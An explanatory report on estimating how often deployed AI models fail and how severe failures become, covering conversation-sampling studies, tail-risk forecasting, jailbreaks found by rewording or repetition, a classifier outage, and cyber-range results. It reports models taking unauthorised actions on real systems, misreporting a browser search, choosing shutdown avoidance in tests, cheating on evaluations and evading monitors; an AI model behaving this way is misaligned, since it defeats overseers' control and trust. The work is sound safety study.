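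To estimate the number of failures, researchers first have to measure the failure rate in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) measured how often conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, might weaken a user's judgement or autonomy. They looked for three patterns: the model distorting the user's beliefs, the user handing moral judgements over to the model, and the user handing over personal decisions and actions.

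The study used 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first removed conversations that were unlikely to show the patterns being studied, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each pattern, so no researcher had to read anyone's chats. For beliefs, a conversation would be rated severe if, for example, the assistant confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot. For actions, a severe rating means that the user leaves many decisions, across several areas of life, to the assistant.

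Anthropic reports severe cases in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases a day for beliefs alone. The same calculation gives about 17,000 a day for actions.

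These counts cover conversations that could distort something. The researchers also looked for signs that they had, such as a user who acted on a false belief, or who sent a message Claude had drafted and then regretted it. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, or 48,000 and 18,000 a day at the same scale. The rate for actions is slightly higher than the rate of severe cases because the researchers also checked conversations rated moderate. They regard both rates as lower bounds, since few people return to a chatbot to say they regret taking its advice.

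The rates are less exact than their decimal places make them look. In the validation test, over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so "moderate" and "severe" counted as agreement. The first filter also discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. The 100 million daily conversations are an assumption about a chatbot of roughly ChatGPT's size, while the rates come from Claude. Sharma and colleagues expect the rates to differ for other companies' models and users.

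The overall rate also depends on what people talk about. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Software development made up about 40% of Claude's traffic. If five in every hundred conversations moved from software to relationships, the overall rate would rise by up to 0.4 percentage points, even if the model stayed the same. ChatGPT's traffic has moved in that general direction. According to UNU, the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to over 70% in the year to mid-2025.

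It is harder to establish whether the rate is rising. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common in this sample, rising sharply around June 2025. A shift in topics cannot fully explain the increase, because rates also rose within the high-risk topics. But people who rate conversations are not typical users, and as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer users send ratings to complain about them, so other kinds of conversations make up a larger share of the sample. If the rise is real, the number of moderate and severe cases has grown faster than use.

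### How common a situation is, and how often the model fails in it

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. It also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, or about 1.25 million messages a day at mid-2025 traffic.

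None of these is a failure in itself. A person who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts creates a situation in which the chatbot may or may not respond well. The failure rate over all messages is the product of two numbers:

failure rate = share of messages in the situation × share of those that the model answers badly.

OpenAI's estimate implies 1.25 million messages a day about self-harm or suicide. OpenAI also reports that the new version of its GPT-5 model behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations on these subjects, up from 77% for the previous version. The remaining 9% can't be used as the failure rate for real messages, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to go badly and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. If the model answered 1% of the real messages badly, it would give 12,500 bad replies a day, or five for every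 million messages of all kinds. The true share could be higher or lower than 1%.

OpenAI gives only a relative change for real traffic, an estimated 65% fall in the rate of replies that are not fully as intended. Even with that fall, the number of such replies would return to its old level once users sent 2.9 times as many messages. That would take nine months at the pace of early 2025, when messages doubled every six months, or two and a half years if messages grow only as fast as OpenAI's user base has since October 2025.

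The same release reported that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Those rates come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, but the groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added to get a total. Replies that were not fully as intended fell by an estimated 65% for mental health emergencies and 80% for emotional attachment.

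Both factors in the formula are uncertain. If five of 10,000 messages really show suicidal thoughts, a detector that finds all five but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others will raise about ten false alarms, so counting flags will overestimate the problem threefold. OpenAI makes this point itself and says that its estimates may change materially. The clinicians whom OpenAI asked to judge the quality of the replies agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, which makes a failure rate of 9% hard to interpret and one of 1% even harder.

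### Have recorded incidents risen with use?

If failures grow with use, the number of recorded harms should grow too. The best-known record is the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports that volunteers submit and editors check. Stanford University's AI Index, which uses the database, counted 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. Over a roughly comparable period, from July 2024 to July 2025, ChatGPT's weekly messages grew about sixfold. If incidents had grown as fast, there would have been about 1,400 in 2025.

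One could read this as evidence that the failure rate fell by about three-quarters, but the count depends on a further factor:

recorded incidents = N × p × chance that a failure enters the record.

That chance is tiny, and there is no reason to think it stays the same. Sharma and colleagues found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, which would come to 17.5 million a year at 100 million conversations a day. Even if all 362 incidents had been of this kind, the database would have captured one in 48,000. Most such cases are too private or too minor for a newspaper to report, and the people involved often don't see a problem. In the feedback data, users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more thumbs up than average.

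Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) explains that the database relies on public media reports and probably undercounts incidents. News coverage depends on novelty. An editor who runs a story about the first lawyer to file a chatbot's invented court cases has little reason to run one about the fiftieth, so the chance of a failure being recorded may fall as that type of failure becomes common. The chance can also rise when journalists take a new interest in AI. The database's editors keep adding incidents to past years as well, so part of the difference between two years' totals may reflect when they added the incidents.

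Many of the incidents in the database also aren't failures in the sense used here. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies the database's reports, finds that systems for generating images, video and voices now account for around half of all incidents, and that the share of incidents that people cause on purpose has grown every year since 2021. A scammer who clones a voice, for example, may be using software that works as its developer promised. Over the same years, the share of incidents due to a system's lack of capability or robustness has fallen, but their number could still have risen. If the share dropped from 30% to 20% while total incidents doubled, the number of these incidents would grow by a third.

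The records are no better at showing whether the average failure has become more serious. For the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently rated the harm in ten incidents. Their agreement scored 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample is very small, but the result is a reason for caution about any trend in severity based on such ratings.

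Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, stresses that counts of AI harms lack a denominator, a measure of how much AI is used. If reported harms double, systems may be failing more often, people may be detecting or reporting more of the failures, or deployment may have doubled. Santoro makes an exception for self-driving cars, because US regulators require companies to report crashes and the companies know how far their cars have driven, which gives a rate per million miles. In hospitals, the denominator could be every output of an AI system, every clinical decision it informs, or every patient encounter in which it is active, and each choice gives a different rate for the same harms.

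Even if analysts knew N, they would still need to know the chance that a failure is recorded, which some other industries have estimated. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a study that found that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. An analyst can therefore estimate the true number of collisions by dividing the recorded number by 0.91. Of the nine safety-critical industries Wei and Heim examined, eight had reporting systems beyond independent databases. For general-purpose AI, they found in July 2025 that only China and the EU had adopted mandatory reporting, and the EU's rules were not yet in force.

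Sampling real conversations, as Sharma and colleagues did, avoids both gaps, because the researchers know how many conversations they drew and check each one in the same way. This method detects only failures that leave a trace in the conversation, and only developers have the logs. To measure a trend, developers would have to repeat the same check on a fresh random sample every few months, before they delete the old conversations.

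## Why do failures appear at scale that testing missed?

Before releasing a new model, a developer has no real traffic from it to sample and has to rely on tests. According to Jones and colleagues, a typical test set contains hundreds to thousands of queries. ChatGPT's users were sending 1.7 million messages a minute in mid-2025.

### How many clean trials a required rate takes

Suppose a model fails at rate p, and a tester runs n independent trials without seeing a failure. The chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np) when p is small. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

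e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n.

A tester therefore needs about 3/r clean trials to show that a model meets a required failure rate r. The chatbot in the worked example needs 3 million clean trials at the start and 22.5 million once its required rate has fallen to about 1.3 in 10 million. If the required rate halves every 4.8 months, the number of clean trials has to double in the same time.

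A model whose true failure rate equals the required rate has a 95% chance of failing at least once in those 22.5 million trials. One failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs 36 million trials in all. To have a 90% chance of no failures in the original 22.5 million, the model's true failure rate must be about 1/28 of the required rate.

Generating 22.5 million replies is feasible, since ChatGPT produced that many in 13 minutes, but judging them is harder. If an automated grader wrongly flags one reply in 10,000, people will have to check 2,250 false alarms, and any failures the grader misses will make the limit too low. The developer also has to repeat the tests for each new model, because the old model's failure-free trials are weak evidence about the new one.

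The rule holds only if the trials are independent draws from the same mix of queries as real use, the system stays the same, and the grader is accurate. Zhao (2026) sets out these conditions for a simple reliability test in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*. Independence is easy to violate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models on maths word problems generated from templates and found that a small set of inputs caused a disproportionate share of the failures. The models still failed on some inputs after a majority vote over several attempts had filtered out random errors. If each prompt either always or never causes a failure, a hundred replies to it give no more information than one. A test of 22.5 million replies to 225,000 prompts would then count as only 225,000 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate would be a hundred times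 higher.

Hard cases, like OpenAI's test conversations about suicide, are good for finding faults, but they don't show how often each fault will cause a failure in use, because the mix of queries differs from what users send. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults were of a kind that would each cause a failure once in roughly 5,000 years of use on average. A tester with one machine would almost certainly never see a given fault of this kind, but 100,000 machines would together run into it about 20 times a year.

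OpenAI has tried testing on real queries. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) cut off past ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. For new kinds of misbehaviour, they set a detection threshold of about 0.003%, which is what the 3/n rule gives for 100,000 conversations. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a behaviour just below that threshold would occur about 75,000 times a day. Williams and colleagues warn that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

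### Forecasting from queries that nearly cause a failure

Jones and colleagues learn more from a small test by measuring how likely each query is to cause a failure. A language model's replies to the same query vary, and the query's *elicitation probability* is the chance that a reply shows the unwanted behaviour. If a model refuses a request for chlorine gas instructions 9,999 times and answers it once, the elicitation probability is about 1 in 10,000. A tester who asks once will almost certainly record the query as safe.

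Jones and colleagues use elicitation probabilities to define three measures of risk in deployment:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among n queries.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0.5.
- *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once.

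All three depend heavily on the few riskiest queries, most of which a small test will not contain. The forecast estimates how risky they will be:

1. Draw a test set of, say, 1,000 queries and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p). One in a million becomes −2.6, and one half becomes 0.37.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and estimate for each the share of all queries that score at least as high. For the top score this is about 1 in 1,000, for the next about 2 in 1,000, and so on.
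4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share against the score.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n, where n is the number of queries in deployment, and convert the score at that point back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a wide class of distributions, the upper tail has approximately this shape.

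Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10^8, and one in 1,000 has at least 1 in 10^4. A tenfold rarer query has halved the exponent. On a straight line, the exponent halves again with every further factor of ten, which gives the figures below. (The last two columns assume that the line describes all queries and that the model answers each query once.)

| Queries | Elicitation probability that one query in this many exceeds | Expected failures | Chance of at least one failure |
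|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0057 | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.057 | 6% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.57 | 43% |
| 1 million | about 1 in 3 | 5.7 | 99.7% |
| 10 million | more than 1 in 2 | 57 | nearly 100% |

The average failure rate is 5.7 per million queries in every row, so the expected number of failures grows only in proportion to use. A larger sample also contains rarer queries, so the worst query gets worse and the chance of at least one failure rises, even though the model is the same. A developer who tested this model on 1,000 queries would most likely see nothing wrong, then see about 57 failures in the first 10 million queries after release. A harm budget already accounts for the growth in expected failures through N, but the last column matters most for a failure that must not happen even once.

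### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, using 100, 500 or 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save compute, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling replies.

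The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time. Forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 were that close 86% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the dangerous errors for a developer with a harm budget, because they can lead it to release a model that will exceed the budget.

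The advantage over the simpler bell-curve method was larger for behaviour frequency, where forecasts were off by a factor of six or seven on average, compared with a factor of thousands for the bell curve. For aggregate risk, the researchers simulated deployments of up to 500,000 queries by drawing repeatedly from the same pool. Forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

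Checking for one specific sentence is a crude way to measure harmful help, because a model can give the same instructions in many wordings. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. Their estimates of worst-query risk were off by a factor of only 1.5 on average. The method also worked fairly well for misaligned actions, such as choosing to avoid a shutdown, though only in multiple-choice questions.

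Except for some simulated ones, these deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than their tests. One day of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 was 2.5 million times larger than a test of 1,000 queries. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend that far, but checking this would require a test about as large as the deployment.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gave the forecast a harder test. It used prompts from real users that a public dataset had marked as toxic, and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, the forecast used 250 prompts to predict the probability for the worst of 2,050, and was about 60 times too low. This extrapolation was much shorter than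 those in the original experiments.

Schwarzer and Niekum trace such underestimates partly to rare kinds of query. In one of their experiments, users try to make a model reveal a password, and 0.32% of the prompts contain a specially optimised attack. A test set of 44 prompts usually contains no such attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts, and no method can predict the attacks from those prompts if the two are largely unrelated. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained the model to make its tail easier to forecast, which cut the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2.

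Other researchers have worked on measuring the probabilities that go into the forecast. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful replies more often. They then reweight each reply by how likely the original model was to write it. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly asking the original model. The method in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) could also supply such probabilities.

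*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a chain of less rare ones. If one prompt in ten leads to a long reply, one in ten of those to a very long reply, and one in ten of those to an extreme one, then the extreme reply has a probability of 1 in 1,000, but no step requires finding anything rarer than 1 in 10. The paper uses as few as 200 queries to estimate how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce excessively long output. Such methods need far fewer trials than the 3/n rule, but their estimates apply only to the kind of queries that the tester chose. Eshra and colleagues use artificially generated queries and say that their results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

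### When failures grow faster than use

The explanation so far covers deployment queries that come from the same distribution as the test queries. Attackers change that distribution on purpose. They try many inputs, keep the one that works and pass it on. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt to the model's replies.

Finding a weak input may not take much skill. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 plain rewordings of each of 309 harmful questions, with no attempt to trick the model under test. For a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 gave a harmful reply about 9 times in 10 million. One of the rewordings raised that to 19%. Persistence also works. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful first answer to 1.6% of 313 such questions, but when the researchers asked each question 10,000 times, 74% produced at least one harmful reply.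 (These are small open models, and the large commercial ones may hold up better.)

Once people share a weak input, the worst-query risk becomes part of the average failure rate. If copies of that rewording made up one query in a million, they would add 1.9 failures per 10 million queries, which alone exceeds the chatbot's required rate of 1.3 in 10 million.

The number of failures can then grow much faster than the number of attackers. If 1,000 attackers each make ten attempts against the model in the table, the best input among their 10,000 attempts works about once in 100 tries. If each attacker then uses that input once, they cause about 10 failures. With 10,000 attackers, the best input among 100,000 attempts works once in 10 tries, so they cause about 1,000 failures, a hundred times as many. This growth slows as the best input's success rate approaches 100%. Sharing an input also carries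 a risk for attackers, because the developer may see it and block it.

Developers try to find the inputs that cause failures before attackers do, but they can't assume they have found the worst ones. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, thezvi (2026) concludes that the UK's AI Security Institute seems much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources.

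New users can have a similar effect without meaning any harm. Suppose a chatbot answers a billion queries a day and fails once per 10 million, or 100 times a day. New users then bring another 100 million queries a day from a field the tests didn't cover, where it fails once per 100,000. Use has grown by 10%, but failures have risen from 100 to 1,100 a day. Existing users can have the same effect as they try more kinds of task over time.

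Schwarzer and Niekum measured how much such a shift can worsen a forecast. When they tested only on the mildest family of password attacks and deployed on the others, the squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. OpenAI's results with ordinary traffic are more reassuring. Williams and colleagues' forecasts of misbehaviour rates were off by a factor of 1.75 on average when based on recent ChatGPT conversations, and by 2.44 when based on public conversations from 2023 and 2024.

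Their largest error came mostly from a different cause, a mismatch between the test setup and the live product. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Without such mismatches, the largest error for any behaviour would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI says it has since fixed what it suspects was the main cause, but Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show how well the method would work if a model suddenly gained new tools or abilities.

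### One fault, 133 million exchanges

Failures can also share a cause, such as a fault in the system around a model. Anthropic disclosed such a case in August 2026. The company runs classifiers, separate programs that should stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the classifiers did not run from May 2025 until April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

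The cause was a flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so nobody received a warning. No test of the classifiers' accuracy could have revealed this. If 133 million independent trials of a working classifier had produced no failures, the 3/n rule would put its failure rate below 2.3 in 100 million. But the 133 million exchanges were closer to a single trial of whether the classifier was running at all.

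Suppose a classifier misses one harmful request in a million when it runs. If it is off for 1% of traffic, it misses about 1% of harmful requests overall, however accurate it is the rest of the time. It could be off for only about 30 seconds a year before outages doubled its overall miss rate. Because classifiers sit outside the model, an outage raises the average harm per failure, s, even if the model fails no more often.

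Anthropic later had one of its models check every message that people had sent in the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which contractors attacked the models on purpose. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. However, the classifiers did nothing to bring about this outcome, and screening did little, since many of the vendors that supplied the contractors could not have stopped even a less capable attacker from being hired.

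A few contractors on the same platforms also exploited a separate flaw to obtain an access key. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. thezvi concludes that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may have reached the model without them, rather than found a jailbreak that gets through them.

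Anthropic says the discovery makes it more likely that other gaps of this kind exist. The company had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk in its first risk report, which came out in February 2026 while the classifiers were still off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes controls the company is building to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

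## How much worse does rising capability make a single failure?

Suppose someone uses a jailbreak, an input designed to get help that a developer trained its model to refuse, and asks the model to break into a company's network. The company loses nothing if the model can only write attack code that doesn't work, but it may lose millions of dollars if the model can carry out the whole attack. The model failed to refuse once in each case, so the failure rate is the same and only the severity, s, differs.

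### How capability raises severity

Rising capability can increase both the chance that a failure leads to harm and the size of that harm, in at least four ways.

Greater skill is the most direct way that rising capability makes a single failure worse. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, notes that the model's strength in software engineering and cybersecurity also makes it better at working around restrictions.

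Permissions determine what a model can damage, and people have more reason to grant them to a model that can use them well. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for research, model training and security. It couldn't manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions Anthropic considered, such as planting backdoors in code or tampering with later models' training data.

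More capable models also work for longer before anyone reviews the result. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) described Claude Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at tasks that would take a human specialist hours. By April, the company put the length of such tasks at "hours or days" for Mythos Preview. If a person checks only the finished task, a mistake at a random point goes unnoticed for half the task on average, so doubling the task's length doubles the average time damage can build up.

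The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured this growth in cybersecurity by how long a human expert would need for the tasks that models complete with 80% reliability. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that this length of time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Later models exceeded AISI's previous trends.

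Finally, people may find a capable model's methods harder to check. Anthropic expects its monitoring to work less well when a model suggests hypotheses or interprets results than when it writes code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, ranks the model among the most capable the company has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

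These increases multiply, so even modest ones can make a failure much worse. If each of the four factors raised the expected harm of a failure by half, severity would be about five times as high. Growth in task length counts as higher exposure (N) if the unit is an action, or as higher severity (s) if the unit is a task. Counting it in both would make the required rate too strict.

### The best-aligned model and the highest risk

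Anthropic's April assessment is the clearest case of a developer concluding that the potential harm from a failure had grown faster than reliability. Anthropic considers both how likely a model is to attempt a harmful action and how likely the attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security. It considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date and had improved its monitoring since Opus 4.6, but it still rated the risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models" because Mythos Preview was much more capable and people used it more autonomously.

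In the model's system card, Anthropic compares it to a mountain guide. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because people hire the experienced guide for harder climbs. Suppose the novice makes a serious mistake on one outing in 100, on paths where it means a sprained ankle. The expert makes one on every thousandth outing, on ridges where it means a death. If a death counts as 1,000 sprained ankles, the expert's outings carry 100 times the expected harm, although the expert makes a tenth as many mistakes. (The comparison flatters AI in one respect, since climbers choose their climb and many people whom an AI failure could harm have chosen nothing.)

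Anthropic concluded that "it is not enough to maintain risk mitigations as capabilities increase" and that its progress on them has to accelerate. The arithmetic supports this if progress has been slower than the growth in severity, as Anthropic's own comparison implies. Suppose that with each model generation severity triples and the failure rate halves, while use stays constant. Expected harm then rises by 50% per generation. To keep harm from rising in the next generation, the developer has to cut the failure rate to a third of its previous level instead of half. To also reverse one earlier generation's increase, it has to cut the rate to two-ninths. A developer whose failure rate already fell as fast as severity rose could keep the same proportional pace.

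The assessment is a judgement, and Anthropic published no figures for N, p or s with it. Part of the increase may also reflect weaker evidence. The jump in capability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than those between earlier releases, so Anthropic gave less weight to its experience with previous models. It had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and wrote that this level of rigour was acceptable for Mythos Preview but would be insufficient for more capable models. Three days after publication, Anthropic narrowed its statement that it saw an achievable path to significant improvement, limiting it to problems like those it had found in Mythos Preview.

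### From "very low" to "low"

In February, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible". The rating stayed at "very low" through the spring and early summer. The summary of the Mythos 5 system card originally listed the risk as "low", but Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" on 25 June to match the main text. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same rating.

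Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic raised its estimate to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic had disclosed three of them on 30 July. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because a misconfigured test environment left them connected to the internet. They were running without cyber safeguards so that testers could measure their abilities. Days later AISI disclosed another incident, in which it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Anthropic blamed poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

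In its September system card, Anthropic attributed the new rating to increased uncertainty after these disclosures. It didn't claim to have measured a rise in severity or the failure rate. Uncertainty alone can raise expected harm. Suppose a company thinks there is a 90% chance that the yearly risk of a disaster is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 1,000. The expected risk is about 1 in 9,200. If an incident leads the company to raise the chance of the higher risk from 10% to 30%, the expected risk nearly triples, even though the company still thinks the lower risk is more likely.

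The ratings also don't all describe the same thing. Anthropic's February definition of sabotage included innocent mistakes in high-stakes settings, while its April definition excluded honest mistakes. The April assessment also left out harm through outside customers, because only a small group of them had access to the model. Axios reports that in August Anthropic was less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2, an unreleased model, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured gains in capability.

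Outsiders have had limited means of checking these judgements. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the AI evaluation organisation METR, is based only on Anthropic's internal August report and is, by the reviewers' own account, relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though the reviewers say that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed in November that the risk was still "low" for the newest Claude model, but described such ratings as "ultimately" a matter of "vibes".

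### Simulated networks as a measure of possible damage

Cybersecurity offers firmer evidence of what a model could do if its safeguards failed. AISI builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a full attack, starting from the point where an attacker has just gained access.

The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, was the first range that a model beat. AISI reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish it, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A later version of Mythos Preview also beat Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

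AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and, unlike The Last Ones, no planted way in. AISI (2026) reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the number of runs.

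| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (small, weakly defended company network) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened company network) | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
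| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With so few runs, small differences could easily be due to chance. Even if both versions of Mythos Preview had a 45% chance of success per run, their totals over ten runs would differ by three or more, as they did here, about a quarter of the time. The results for Zero Energy are much clearer, because twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions.

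The attacks were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 per run, by AISI's figures. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). But AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore indicates how severe the consequences of a successful jailbreak could be, but not how often jailbreaks succeed.

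Developers may make this kind of failure more severe without trying to. The Decoder reports that AISI increasingly sees skill at cyberattacks as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy.

### Why a capability score is not a measure of harm

The real damage a model causes depends on several factors besides its capability score. Suppose 1,000 people a month try to use a model to attack networks like Zero Energy. The safeguards fail for 1% of them, the model succeeds in 80% of those cases, and defenders stop nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. That makes 0.8 break-ins a month. Only the 80% comes from the capability score. If defenders stopped 99 in 100, the same model would cause a tenth as many break-ins.

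A test also can't measure further growth in capability once a model gets a perfect score. GPT-6.2 Astra's successor can't score higher than 12 out of 12 on Zero Energy, but it may be able to break into even harder networks, where a break-in does more harm.

The scores themselves depend on the test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, including on attacks against real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, while neither model solved any of the most difficult class. The newer model was therefore 4.5, 2 or 2.3 times as successful, depending on the difficulty, and on AISI's hardest range success went from none of the attempts to all of them. An analyst who used such ratios to measure the growth in severity could get almost any answer,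 depending on the test chosen.

Partial scores are no easier to convert into harm. Mythos Preview completed 38% more steps of The Last Ones than Opus 4.6 did, but an attacker who gets halfway to a company's customer records may have nothing to sell. AISI found that letting agents use more computing changes both their measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. It also found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests, so some successes may not reflect the skill being tested.

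### From severity to a required rate

The FAA sorts failures into classes by their effect on the aircraft and the people in it, which avoids putting an exact number on severity. The last column below illustrates how someone might sort failures of AI agents, and no regulator has adopted it.

| Class | What happens in aviation | Allowed probability per flight hour | A comparable failure of an agent |
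|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 | A user has to repeat a task |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | A team loses several days' work |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | A hospital's records are unavailable for a day |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A city loses power in winter |

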